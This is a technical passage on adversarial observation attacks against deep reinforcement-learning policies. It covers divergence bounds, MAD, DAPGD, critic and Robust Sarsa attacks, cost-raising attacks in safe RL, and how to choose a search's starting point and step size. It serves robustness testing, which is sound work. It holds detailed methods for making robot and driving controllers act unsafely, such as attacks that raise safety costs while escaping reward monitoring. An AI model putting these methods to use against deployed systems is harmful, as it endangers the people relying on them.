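The theoretical case for divergence is a bound on how much value any adversary can destroy. The bound uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$ over all states $s$ and all $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$, and let $R$ be the largest absolute reward. A short argument gives the bound:

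1. Every action value lies between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so two actions in the same state differ by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$.
2. In one step, the perturbation moves at most a share $\delta$ of the probability from better actions to worse ones. This costs at most $2R\delta/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The adversary can do this at every step. The discounted costs add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the cost of one step.

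The total loss in value is therefore at most:

$$V^\pi(s) - V^{\pi \circ \nu}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\pi \circ \nu$ is the policy acting on the adversary's observations. Zhang and colleagues reached almost the same result by adapting an earlier theorem on the difference between two policies. Their constant is $2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]R$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 19,800 times the largest reward, compared with 20,000 times in the argument above.

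The lower figure appears to be a mistake. For example, an agent might earn 1 at every step until it takes a fatal action, and −1 at every step from then on. If the adversary raises the probability of the fatal action from 0 to 0.00001, the agent loses 0.1998 in value, slightly more than the 0.1980 that the published constant allows. The 1% error makes no practical difference.

The size of the constant matters much more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every state value lies between $-100R$ and $100R$, so no adversary can reduce a state's value by more than $200R$. The bound is below that limit, and so useful, only if $\delta$ is below about 1%. If rewards are never negative, the greatest possible loss is $100R$ and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. For a Gaussian policy with one motor, a total variation of 1% corresponds to moving the mean by 0.025 standard deviations, far less than the policy's random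 variation from one step to the next.

Within that narrow range, the bound can be nearly exact. If the adversary gives the agent in the example a 0.1% chance of taking the fatal action at each step, the loss is 18.2 and the bound is 20. In most tasks the loss is further below the bound, because an agent can usually recover from one bad action.

The bound also shows only that a policy loses little reward if its action distribution never changes much. That is a good reason to train policies for small divergence, but an attacker needs a large divergence to cause a large loss, and often it doesn't. If a car can pass a tree equally well on either side, an observation that switches it from always passing on the left to always passing on the right has a total variation of 1 but doesn't reduce its reward.

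### When divergence picks the wrong target

Suppose a robot has two motors and the value of an action in the current state is:

$$Q(s,a) = -0.1\,a_1^2 - 10\,a_2^2$$

The clean action, $(0,0)$, is the best action. Suppose one observation in the ball moves the action to $(0.5, 0)$ and another moves it to $(0, 0.2)$. The damage is $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$ for the first and $10 \times 0.04 = 0.4$ for the second. With $\Sigma$ equal to the identity matrix, as for DDPG, the squared distances are 0.25 and 0.04, so MAD selects the first observation, which does one-sixteenth as much damage as the second.

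A Gaussian policy may partly correct this. Random variation in the second motor greatly reduces the reward, so training may reduce that variation. If the standard deviations are 0.5 for the first motor and 0.1 for the second, the divergences are 0.5 and 2, and MAD selects the harmful observation. But the correction is crude because $\Sigma$ is the same in every state, while a knee motor may affect the reward a great deal when the foot is on the ground and hardly at all when the foot is in the air.

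### The Bhattacharyya distance

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, proposed another way to compare the two distributions. Their attack, DAPGD, maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the overlap between two distributions shrinks:

$$L_{\mathrm{B}}(\hat{s}) = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,\pi(a \mid s)}\; da$$

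When actions are discrete, a sum replaces the integral. *CIVA* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that learn a model of their environment from images, uses this discrete form of DAPGD as a baseline.

Duan and colleagues object to attacks that sample one action from the clean policy and one from the perturbed policy, then increase the squared difference between them. If the perturbation moves the mean action by 0.05 but the actions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two samples is mostly noise, and the gradient can easily point the wrong way. Comparing the two action distributions, rather than samples from them, removes that noise.

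They tested DAPGD on three simulated driving tasks in which a car reaches a goal, drives in a circle or presses buttons. The policies control speed and steering, and were trained with TRPO and no defence. The radius was 0.1, and each search took 50 or 100 steps. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 episodes, using whichever number of steps lowered it more.

| Task | No attack | PGD on sampled actions | TPGD | DAPGD |
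|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

TPGD comes from a robust training method for image classifiers and maximises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs. It did almost as much damage as DAPGD on two of the three tasks. Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced the reward by 18.67% more than the best baseline on average, but the extra reduction varied widely between tasks, from 4.8% on Circle and 6.5% on Goal to 44.7% on Button. On Goal, the extra reduction was smaller than the variation between repeated experiments.

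The Gaussian formula explains why the two attacks are so similar. If both distributions have the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is:

$$L_{\mathrm{B}}(\hat{s}) = \tfrac{1}{8}\,\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s})\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s})\big)$$

When the covariance is fixed, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The two gradients then have the same sign everywhere, so two searches with sign steps and the same starting point follow the same path. Duan and colleagues ran a separate test on the Button task, in which they replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with KL divergence and two other measures. The Bhattacharyya distance did the most damage at every number of steps. If their policies had a fixed covariance, as many TRPO implementations do, its advantage over KL divergence must have come from the random starting points or the episodes.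 If the covariance changed with the observation, the two losses differ.

The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence for using the whole distribution, as MAD had already done in 2020, than for using the Bhattacharyya distance. Duan and colleagues did not include MAD among their baselines. The published listing for DAPGD adds the clipped offset to the perturbed observation instead of the true one, which can push the result out of the ball, so a reimplementation should use the ordinary projection.

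### Lowering the value of the chosen action

A critic lets the search aim at lost reward instead of movement. For a deterministic policy, the objective is:

$$L_Q(\hat{s}) = -Q\big(s, \pi(\hat{s})\big)$$

The gradient passes through both the critic and the policy. The critic's gradient gives the changes to the action that would lower its value in the true state, and the policy's gradient gives the changes to the observation that would produce them. In the two-motor example, $Q$ falls a hundred times faster along the second motor than along the first at the same distance from the centre. If changes to the observation can move both motors equally easily, the search will mainly move the second.

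The first argument of $Q$ has to stay at the true state throughout the search. Write $s^0$ for the true state and $s^k$ for the candidate after $k$ steps. Pattanaik and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack for DDPG, used the gradient of $Q(s^k, \pi(s^k))$, which has two terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_x Q(x,a)}_{\text{state term}} \;+\; \underbrace{J_\pi(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_a Q(x,a)}_{\text{action term}} \qquad \text{at } x = s^k,\; a = \pi(s^k)$$

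Here $J_\pi$ is the matrix of derivatives of the policy's outputs with respect to its inputs. The attack needs only the action term, with $Q$ evaluated at $s^0$. The state term measures how the value would change if the agent really were in a different state. The adversary cannot move the agent, so this term is irrelevant to the attack, even though it can be larger than the action term.

The corridor robot shows how the state term can push the search in the wrong direction. The robot is 1.00 m from the wall, and its value falls as it gets closer. A search that lowers $Q(s^k, \pi(s^k))$ will therefore tend towards a reading of 0.95 m, which makes the robot steer away from the wall a little more than necessary and stay safe. The harmful reading is 1.05 m, which makes the robot steer too close.

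Zhang and colleagues corrected the gradient to that of $Q(s^0, \pi(s^k))$ and found that the new version worked better. As a safeguard, the original attack sampled several distances along its gradient and kept the candidate with the lowest $Q(s^0, \pi(\hat{s}))$, which is the right quantity to compare. But the candidates all lay along one line, and the state term in the gradient could point that line away from the harmful observations.

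Minimising the state value $V(\hat{s})$ is a less obvious form of the same mistake. An attacker might do this with PPO, which learns $V$ but no $Q$. For a deterministic policy, $V^\pi(\hat{s})$ is by definition $Q^\pi(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s}))$, so this is the uncorrected objective. Minimising it searches for an observation of a bad situation instead of one that causes a bad action. If the observation falsely indicates that the agent is about to fall, a well-trained policy may move more carefully.

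Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on an undefended PPO policy for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. The average reward was 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 with it. This is only weak evidence that the attack helped the agent, because rewards without an attack had a standard deviation of 1,074 over 50 episodes, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, minimising $V(\hat{s})$ lowered the reward from 3,168 to 1,799, so in some tasks the observations of bad situations evidently also lead to bad actions.

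Even the corrected objective depends on the critic. Gradient ascent gets poor directions from a critic that estimates values poorly, and no direction where the critic is flat. Using critics from training to compare policies is also questionable, since a policy may look robust only because its critic was bad. A tester may also receive a finished policy without its critic.

### A critic trained for the attack

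Zhang and colleagues' robust Sarsa (RS) attack avoids the training critic by learning a new one for the frozen policy. Sarsa is an older algorithm that learns $Q$ from sequences of a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. The tester lets the agent act without an adversary, records these sequences and trains a network $Q_{\mathrm{RS}}$ to minimise:

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q_{\mathrm{RS}}(s'_i,a'_i) - Q_{\mathrm{RS}}(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q_{\mathrm{RS}}(s_i,\hat{a}) - Q_{\mathrm{RS}}(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

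The first sum trains the critic to estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second sum penalises the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Here $B(a_i)$ is a small set of actions around $a_i$, such as a ball of radius 0.05 when actions range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty is necessary because the critic is a neural network and has adversarial examples of its own. Without the penalty, the search may find an action to which $Q_{\mathrm{RS}}$ gives a very low value, although the action is almost identical to the clean one and just as good. The second sum contains another inner maximisation, this time over actions. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound from convex relaxation, a method that bounds a network's output over a whole set of inputs. They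 enlarged the set of actions gradually during training. Once the critic was trained, the attack lowered $Q_{\mathrm{RS}}(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$ in the usual way.

They also tried a mixture of the two attacks, which minimises:

$$\alpha\, Q_{\mathrm{RS}}(s, \pi(\hat{s})) - (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{MAD}}(\hat{s})$$

The weight $\alpha$ has to balance quantities of very different sizes. If action values are in the hundreds and the divergence is around 1, equal weights would leave the divergence with almost no influence, so a balanced mixture needs a small $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues state that $\alpha$ is typically close to 1 because action values may be much larger than the divergence. This seems to reverse the two weights. They tried several values and reported the one that did the most damage.

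The table gives their 2020 results for one undefended PPO policy per task, as average rewards over 50 episodes. The random attack picks a point in the ball without searching. The radii are the same as in the earlier table of tasks. Walker2d is a two-legged robot.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic, minimising $V(\hat{s})$ | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
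| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| RS without the penalty | 2,757 | 2,225 | 716 |
| RS | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| RS and MAD mixed | 734 | 927 | 884 |

Walker2d shows most clearly the risk of relying on one objective. MAD did no more damage there than random perturbations, so a tester who ran only MAD would have called the policy robust. But RS cut the reward by 80% within the same ball. Much as in the two-motor example, the harmful observations were not the ones that moved the action furthest. In Humanoid, however, MAD removed 78% of the reward and came close to RS without a critic.

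The penalty made a large difference in Hopper, where RS without it barely outperformed random perturbations. In Humanoid, RS was stronger without the penalty, and its result of 716 is the lowest in that column. Zhang and colleagues reported this result only in a separate comparison, and gave 884 as the result of the best attack. Their RS figures come from trying several values of $\lambda$ and keeping the most damaging result. If they had included $\lambda = 0$, RS could not have done worse than the version without the penalty.

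Results for undefended DDPG policies are also mixed. The penalty lowered the reward under attack from 700 to 336 in Ant and from 1,362 to 606 in Hopper. It made almost no difference in Walker2d (951 without it, 959 with it) and slightly weakened the attack in Reacher. A tester should search over values of $\lambda$, including zero.

Unlike MAD, RS requires the tester to run the policy in its environment, observe the rewards and train a new network, possibly several times. The critic's values also describe what happens if the agent acts normally after the current step, whereas a real attack continues. They may therefore be wrong for actions that are harmless by themselves but leave the agent exposed to the next perturbation.

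### Reward and cost critics in safe reinforcement learning

Lost reward is the wrong measure of harm when the task has a separate safety limit. Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for each step spent outside a permitted area. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold $\kappa$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, proposed two attacks for this setting, using one critic for cost, $Q_c$, and another for reward, $Q_r$:

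$$\text{maximum cost:}\;\; \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] \qquad \text{maximum reward:}\;\; \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right]$$

Both formulas keep the true state as the first argument, as Zhang and colleagues' corrected gradient does. The maximum-cost attack is the obvious choice. The maximum-reward attack exploits the fact that many tasks give agents more reward for breaking the rules; for example, a car may get more reward by driving faster than its speed limit.

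Maximising the reward can lead to unsafe behaviour because the best safe policy already has the highest reward of all policies whose cost is within $\kappa$. If an attack raises that policy's reward further, the cost of the resulting behaviour must exceed $\kappa$. Such an attack is also hard to notice for anyone who monitors only the reward. This argument assumes that the ball is large enough for the attack to raise the reward, and that the trained policy is close to the best safe one.

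Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the Run tasks, the agent earns reward for speed but must stay under a speed limit and within two boundaries. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for driving in a circle that extends beyond the safe area. The policies were trained with PPO and a penalty for cost, without robust training. The table gives averages over five training runs with 50 episodes each. "Adaptive MAD" is a version of MAD that acts only when the expected future cost is already high.

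| Task | Clean reward | Clean cost | Cost, adaptive MAD | Cost, maximum cost | Cost, maximum reward | Reward, maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 122 |
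| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 232 |

Ordinary MAD was good at lowering the reward but mostly failed to raise the cost, and in Car-Circle it raised the cost less than random perturbations did. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent performing badly may stay away from dangerous areas. For example, a stopped car cannot exceed a speed limit. Adaptive MAD raised the cost more because it attacked when the agent was near danger, but in five of the six tasks it still raised the cost far less than the two critic-based attacks did.

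The maximum-reward attack caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack in three tasks and about the same in two. By definition, an exact maximum-cost attack would cause at least as much cost as any other attack, so the result suggests a weakness in the cost critic or in the search. One likely reason is that the policies rarely broke a rule during normal operation, which left the cost critic with few examples to learn from, while rewards arrived at almost every step.

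Drone-Circle is the exception to both claims about the maximum-reward attack. The reward fell from 707 to 122, so the attack was easy to notice and failed at its own objective, and adaptive MAD caused more cost. In Car-Circle the reward also fell, from 447 to 296, though the cost rose sharply. The reward critic estimates returns for an agent that acts on clean observations after the current step, so its estimates may be inaccurate once a continuing attack has driven the robot into unfamiliar states. A tester who cares about safety should run both critic-based attacks and adaptive MAD, and report the highest cost any of them causes.

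## Choosing the starting point when the gradient is zero

If the objective measures how far the action distribution has moved, as in MAD, its gradient is zero at the true observation $s$. A search that starts at $s$ therefore stays there, even though $s$ is an obvious starting point because it always lies in $B(s)$.

Let $\delta = \hat{s} - s$ be the perturbation and $D(\delta)$ the divergence between the policy's action distributions at $s$ and $s + \delta$. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal, so $D$ has its minimum at $\delta = 0$. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so $\nabla D(0) = 0$. The usual numerical libraries return 0 for $\mathrm{sign}(0)$, so the sign step does not move the candidate, and the next step computes the same zero gradient. An $\ell_2$ step also fails, because it divides the gradient by its norm and both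 are zero.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019) made this observation about image classifiers in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so it applies to the KL divergence, the Bhattacharyya distance and the squared distance between actions. The unsquared distance has a sharp point at its minimum, like $|x|$ at 0, so it has no gradient there, and software returns either zero or an error value.

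This failure is easy to miss. A tester gets the same score with and without the attack, at every radius, and may conclude that the policy is perfectly robust. A trainer who adds the divergence to the loss as a penalty gets a penalty of zero in every state, so the robust training is equivalent to ordinary training but takes more compute. Rounding can also hide the problem. With discrete actions, the computed probabilities may add up to 0.9999999 instead of 1, which can leave a gradient of about $10^{-8}$. Taking the sign turns that into a full-sized step, so the search works only because of the rounding error.

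### Objectives that slope at the true observation

Cross-entropy usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean observation because it compares the policy's output with a label rather than with the clean distribution. Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. The label gives the preferred action a probability of 1, so the gradient with respect to the network's three logits is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. Backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the observation, which the search can use for its first step. This gradient is very small only if the policy is almost certain of its action or its logits hardly depend on the observation.

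The problem returns if the programmer passes the clean probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ as the target instead of the label. Cross-entropy then equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so it has the same minimum, and the gradient there is $(0, 0, 0)$.

The critic objective $-Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$ has the gradient $-J_\pi^\top \nabla_a Q(s,a)$ at the clean action. This is nonzero unless the clean action is at a peak of the critic or the policy's output is flat. DDPG makes a peak more likely because it trains its policy to choose the action with the highest $Q$. In the two-motor example, the clean action $(0,0)$ is at the peak, so a critic attack that starts at $s$ has zero gradient and cannot move, just like MAD.

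Real policies rarely reach the peak exactly, and the critic that Robust Sarsa trains separately will usually have its peak somewhere else, so the gradient at $s$ is usually not zero. But if the true slope is small, errors in the critic can easily determine the direction of the first step. Starting slightly away from $s$ requires no extra gradients, so it is worth doing for critic attacks too.

### The divergence near the true observation

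The gradient at $s$ carries no information about which direction is most harmful, but the curvature does. Take a Gaussian policy with the same covariance $\Sigma$ in every state, and let $J$ be the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of its mean. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the mean by about $J\delta$. Putting this into the Gaussian formula for the KL divergence gives:

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J\delta)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (J\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = J^\top \Sigma^{-1} J$$

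For discrete actions, the same approximation holds with $F = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where $p$ lists the action probabilities at the clean observation and $J$ holds the derivatives of the network's logits with respect to the observation.

$F$ has one row and one column for each input. Its eigenvectors are the directions that $F$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalues are the stretching factors. In an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the worst small perturbation has length $\epsilon$ and points along $v_1$, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$. The divergence it produces is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

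Hopper has 11 inputs but only three motors, so at least eight of the 11 eigenvalues of $F$ are zero. To a first approximation, perturbations along the corresponding eigenvectors don't change the mean action. On average, at most 3/11 of a random perturbation's squared length lies in the remaining directions, which helps explain why random attacks do so little damage.

The maximum is harder to find over the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a box. The approximate divergence is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. A tester could check all 2,048 corners of Hopper's box, but Humanoid's has more than $10^{113}$, and no known fast method finds the best corner for every possible $F$.

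In both balls, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ have the same approximate divergence. So if $\delta$ is a worst perturbation, $-\delta$ is too, and nothing distinguishes the two near $s$.

### An example with two inputs

The smallest useful example is a policy with two inputs and one motor. Its mean is $w \cdot s$ with $w = (3, -1)$, its standard deviation is $\sigma = 0.5$, the true observation is the origin, and the radius is $\epsilon = 0.1$. Because the mean is linear, the approximation is exact:

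$$D(\delta) = \frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{2\sigma^2} = 2\,(w \cdot \delta)^2, \qquad \nabla D(\delta) = 4\,(w \cdot \delta)\,w, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & -12 \\ -12 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the origin, $w \cdot \delta = 0$ and the gradient vanishes, as it must.

The divergence in the $\ell_\infty$ ball reaches its maximum of 0.32 at the corner $(0.1, -0.1)$, where $w \cdot \delta = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. The opposite corner, $(-0.1, 0.1)$, gives the same divergence. The other two corners give only 0.08 because the effects of the two inputs partly cancel.

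In the $\ell_2$ ball, the divergence is largest at about $(0.095, -0.032)$ and at its mirror image. This point lies along $w$, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 40, where the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 40 = 0.2$.

The other eigenvector points along $(1, 3)$ and has an eigenvalue of zero. If the first input rises by 0.01 and the second by 0.03, the mean stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero along the whole line through the origin in this direction. From any point off that line, sign steps lead to one of the two best corners if they are small enough and there are enough of them.

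### Random starts and tiny offsets

A random start picks the first candidate from anywhere in the ball. For $\ell_\infty$, the search draws each input's change separately:

$$x^0_i = s_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \text{ uniform on } [-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

A random start requires no gradient evaluations, and the chance of it landing exactly on the flat line is zero. In the example, random starts have an average divergence of 0.067 before the first search step. Random starts also help with a single gradient step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Wong and colleagues with adding them to FGSM.

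For an $\ell_2$ ball, the search can draw a vector of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers, one per input, scale it to length 1 and multiply it by $\epsilon U^{1/n}$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The exponent spreads the points evenly through the ball's volume. With Hopper's 11 inputs, half of the starting points lie more than $0.94\epsilon$ from the centre.

A random start may be on the wrong side of the ball, where an input may have to move up to $2\epsilon$, twice as far as from the centre. Suppose the search in the example starts at $(-0.02, -0.10)$ and takes ten sign steps of 0.01. The gradient points towards $(0.1, -0.1)$, but the first input reaches only 0.08, so the final divergence is 0.23 instead of 0.32.

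TRADES, the training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, uses a much smaller offset:

$$x^0 = s + 0.001\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\xi$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The search then takes projected sign steps as usual. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the radius was 0.031 and the search took ten steps of 0.007. The offset in each pixel was typically about 3% of the radius. In the two-input example, an offset of $(0.001, 0.002)$ gives a gradient of $(0.012, -0.004)$. The components are small, but their signs already point to the best corner.

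The right offset depends on the scale of the observation. A standard deviation of 0.001 is about 1% of Hopper's radius but a quarter of the 1/255 radius for Atari, so a fixed fraction of $\epsilon$ is safer. An offset that is too small makes the gradient inaccurate, because 32-bit arithmetic stores policy outputs around 1 to only about seven digits. A change of a millionth in those outputs then has only about one reliable digit.

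With a tiny offset, chance also determines which of the two mirror-image directions the search follows. This makes no difference in the linear example, but it can matter a lot when the policy's mean is nonlinear. Suppose the mean is $w \cdot s + (w \cdot s)^2$ instead. At $(0.1, -0.1)$ the mean moves by $0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56$ and the divergence is 0.63. At the mirror image it moves by $-0.4 + 0.16 = -0.24$ and the divergence is 0.12. About half of the searches from a tiny offset will end at the weaker corner. Running the search from both $\xi$ and $-\xi$ solves this problem with twice the computation, but a policy with more peaks needs more varied starts.

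### Power iteration

Instead of relying on a random direction, the search can first estimate the most sensitive one. Power iteration, a standard method for finding the largest eigenvector of a matrix, starts with a random direction $d$ of length 1 and repeats:

$$d \leftarrow \frac{F d}{\lVert F d \rVert_2}$$

Each multiplication by $F$ stretches the part of $d$ along $v_1$ more than the rest, so $d$ gradually turns towards $v_1$. Each round multiplies the size of the other parts, relative to the part along $v_1$, by at most $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue. If $\lambda_2$ is half of $\lambda_1$, ten rounds reduce the rest to about a thousandth of its original relative size. If $\lambda_2$ is 90% of $\lambda_1$, the part along the second eigenvector still has about a third of its original relative size after ten rounds.

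The search does not need to compute $F$, which has 141,376 entries for Humanoid. For a small number $h$, the gradient of the divergence at $s + hd$ is approximately $hFd$, and dividing this gradient by its length removes the factor $h$. Each round therefore needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as a step of ordinary ascent.

In the two-input example, $Fd = 4(w \cdot d)w$, so one round finds the direction of $w$ from almost any starting direction. With the resulting $d$, the search over the $\ell_2$ ball can start at $s + \epsilon d$, which is already the optimum. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, it can start at $s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(d)$, which is one of the best corners. With several motors, the signs of $v_1$ may not give the best corner, but they are usually a reasonable starting point.

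Power iteration is most useful when training allows only one or two gradients per state. A longer $\ell_2$ search from a tiny offset turns towards $v_1$ anyway, because its first gradient is approximately $F$ times the offset. $F$ describes the policy only near $s$, so at a radius as large as Reacher's 1.5 standard deviations, the most sensitive direction at the centre may be very different from the direction of the worst observation at the edge.

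### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Another option is to add noise at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) was designed to draw random samples that favour points where some function $g$ is low. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020), which applies such sampling to the training of agents, uses the standard rule. With step size $\eta$ and temperature $T$, it is:

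$$z^{k+1} = z^k - \eta\,\nabla g(z^k) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi^k$$

To maximise an objective $L$ over the ball, we set $g = -L$, which turns the minus sign into a plus, and project after each step. The noise moves the first candidate off the flat point and can later push the search out of a shallow peak. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of PGD. Because the last candidate includes fresh noise, the search should keep the best candidate it has visited.

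Zhang and colleagues used SGLD for the inner maximisation in their robust training. The rule printed in their 2020 paper is:

$$\hat{s}^{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\hat{s}^k - \eta\,\nabla L(\hat{s}^k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi^k\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, $1/T$. The rule has a minus sign, although the aim is to maximise $L$. The noise is also far too large. With the paper's values of $\beta = 10^{-5}$ and $\eta = 0.0075$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.015/10^{-5}} \approx 39$, while the radius of the ball is 0.075. Projection then moves more than 99% of the inputs to the edge of their range, in a direction almost unrelated to the gradient.

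The value $10^{-5}$ may be the temperature, not its inverse. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 0.0004, a sensible size for that radius. This wouldn't explain the minus sign, though, and the sign matters much more when the noise is small, because the search keeps returning to the true observation.

The two-input example shows how much these details matter. The table gives the average divergence after ten steps starting from the true observation, with step size $\eta = 0.01$, a tenth of the radius. The maximum is 0.32.

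| Version of the rule | Noise | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 45 | 0.20 |
| Minus sign, temperature $10^{-5}$ | 0.00045 | 0.000006 |
| Plus sign, temperature $10^{-5}$ | 0.00045 | 0.0035 |
| Plus sign, step of $0.01 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\text{gradient} + \text{noise})$ | 0.00045 | 0.30 |

The gradient is tiny near $s$, so correcting the sign and the noise isn't enough. The third version increases the offset by only about 40% per step, so it covers little of the ball in ten steps. The last version moves each input by 0.01 no matter how small the gradient is. Its first step goes in a random direction, and the remaining nine go towards one of the two best corners.

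The printed rule does well in this example only because two of the four corners are optimal. For a linear policy with one motor and $n$ equally important inputs, a random corner gives on average $1/n$ of the maximum divergence, which is 9% with Hopper's 11 inputs and 0.3% with Humanoid's 376.

Random perturbations can also be a poor substitute for a search during training. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xing and colleagues compared TRADES with an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the training images instead of searching. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the noise-trained network classified 0.15% of images correctly, while the stronger version of TRADES classified 56.61% correctly.

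The policies that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained with SGLD did much better than one might expect from that comparison. *SA DDPG*, the guide to part of their released code, lists the lowest average reward under five attacks for the policy of median robustness among 11 training runs. In Ant, SGLD training raised this reward from 142 to 2,007. In InvertedPendulum, where the maximum is 1,000, SGLD training raised it from 92 to 423, while training with convex relaxation raised it to 1,000.

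These gains make it unlikely that the training followed the printed rule with small noise, since the penalty would have been close to zero. They don't rule out the rule exactly as printed, because such training could also have made the policies more robust. A penalty at random corners lowers the sum of $F$'s eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed that sum. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the plus sign, choose the noise relative to the radius, and check that the divergence rises during the search.

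## Setting step size, number of steps and restarts

After choosing a starting point, we have to choose the step size $\eta$, the number of steps $K$ and the number of restarts. If the steps are too short, the search stops before it reaches the edge of the ball. If they are too long, it can jump back and forth over the worst observation.

### Why the search ignores the gradient's size

Let $g$ be the gradient of the objective at the current candidate. A small move $d$ raises the objective by about $g^\top d$. The best moves of size $\eta$ in the two norms are:

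$$d_\infty = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad d_2 = \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The sign step raises the objective by about $\eta \sum_i |g_i|$, and the normalised step raises it by about $\eta \lVert g \rVert_2$.

Korkmaz's general formula for FGSM divides the gradient by its $p$-norm, which gives the normalised step for $p = 2$. For $p = \infty$, it differs from the sign step, because dividing by the largest component changes only that input by the full $\epsilon$. In the two-input example from the previous section, where the policy's mean is $w \cdot s$ with $w = (3, -1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a perturbation of about $(0.1, -0.033)$ and a divergence of 0.22, while the sign step reaches the corner $(0.1, -0.1)$, where the divergence has its maximum of 0.32. Korkmaz's iterated version uses the sign of the gradient.

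Both kinds of step discard the gradient's size, which depends on factors largely unrelated to the distance to the worst observation. If we count rewards in hundredths of a point instead of points, a critic's gradient becomes 100 times larger. If a policy gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is at most 0.0001 in each component. A raw step $\eta g$ would then hardly move the observation. In a state where the policy is undecided, the same $\eta$ could move it across the ball.

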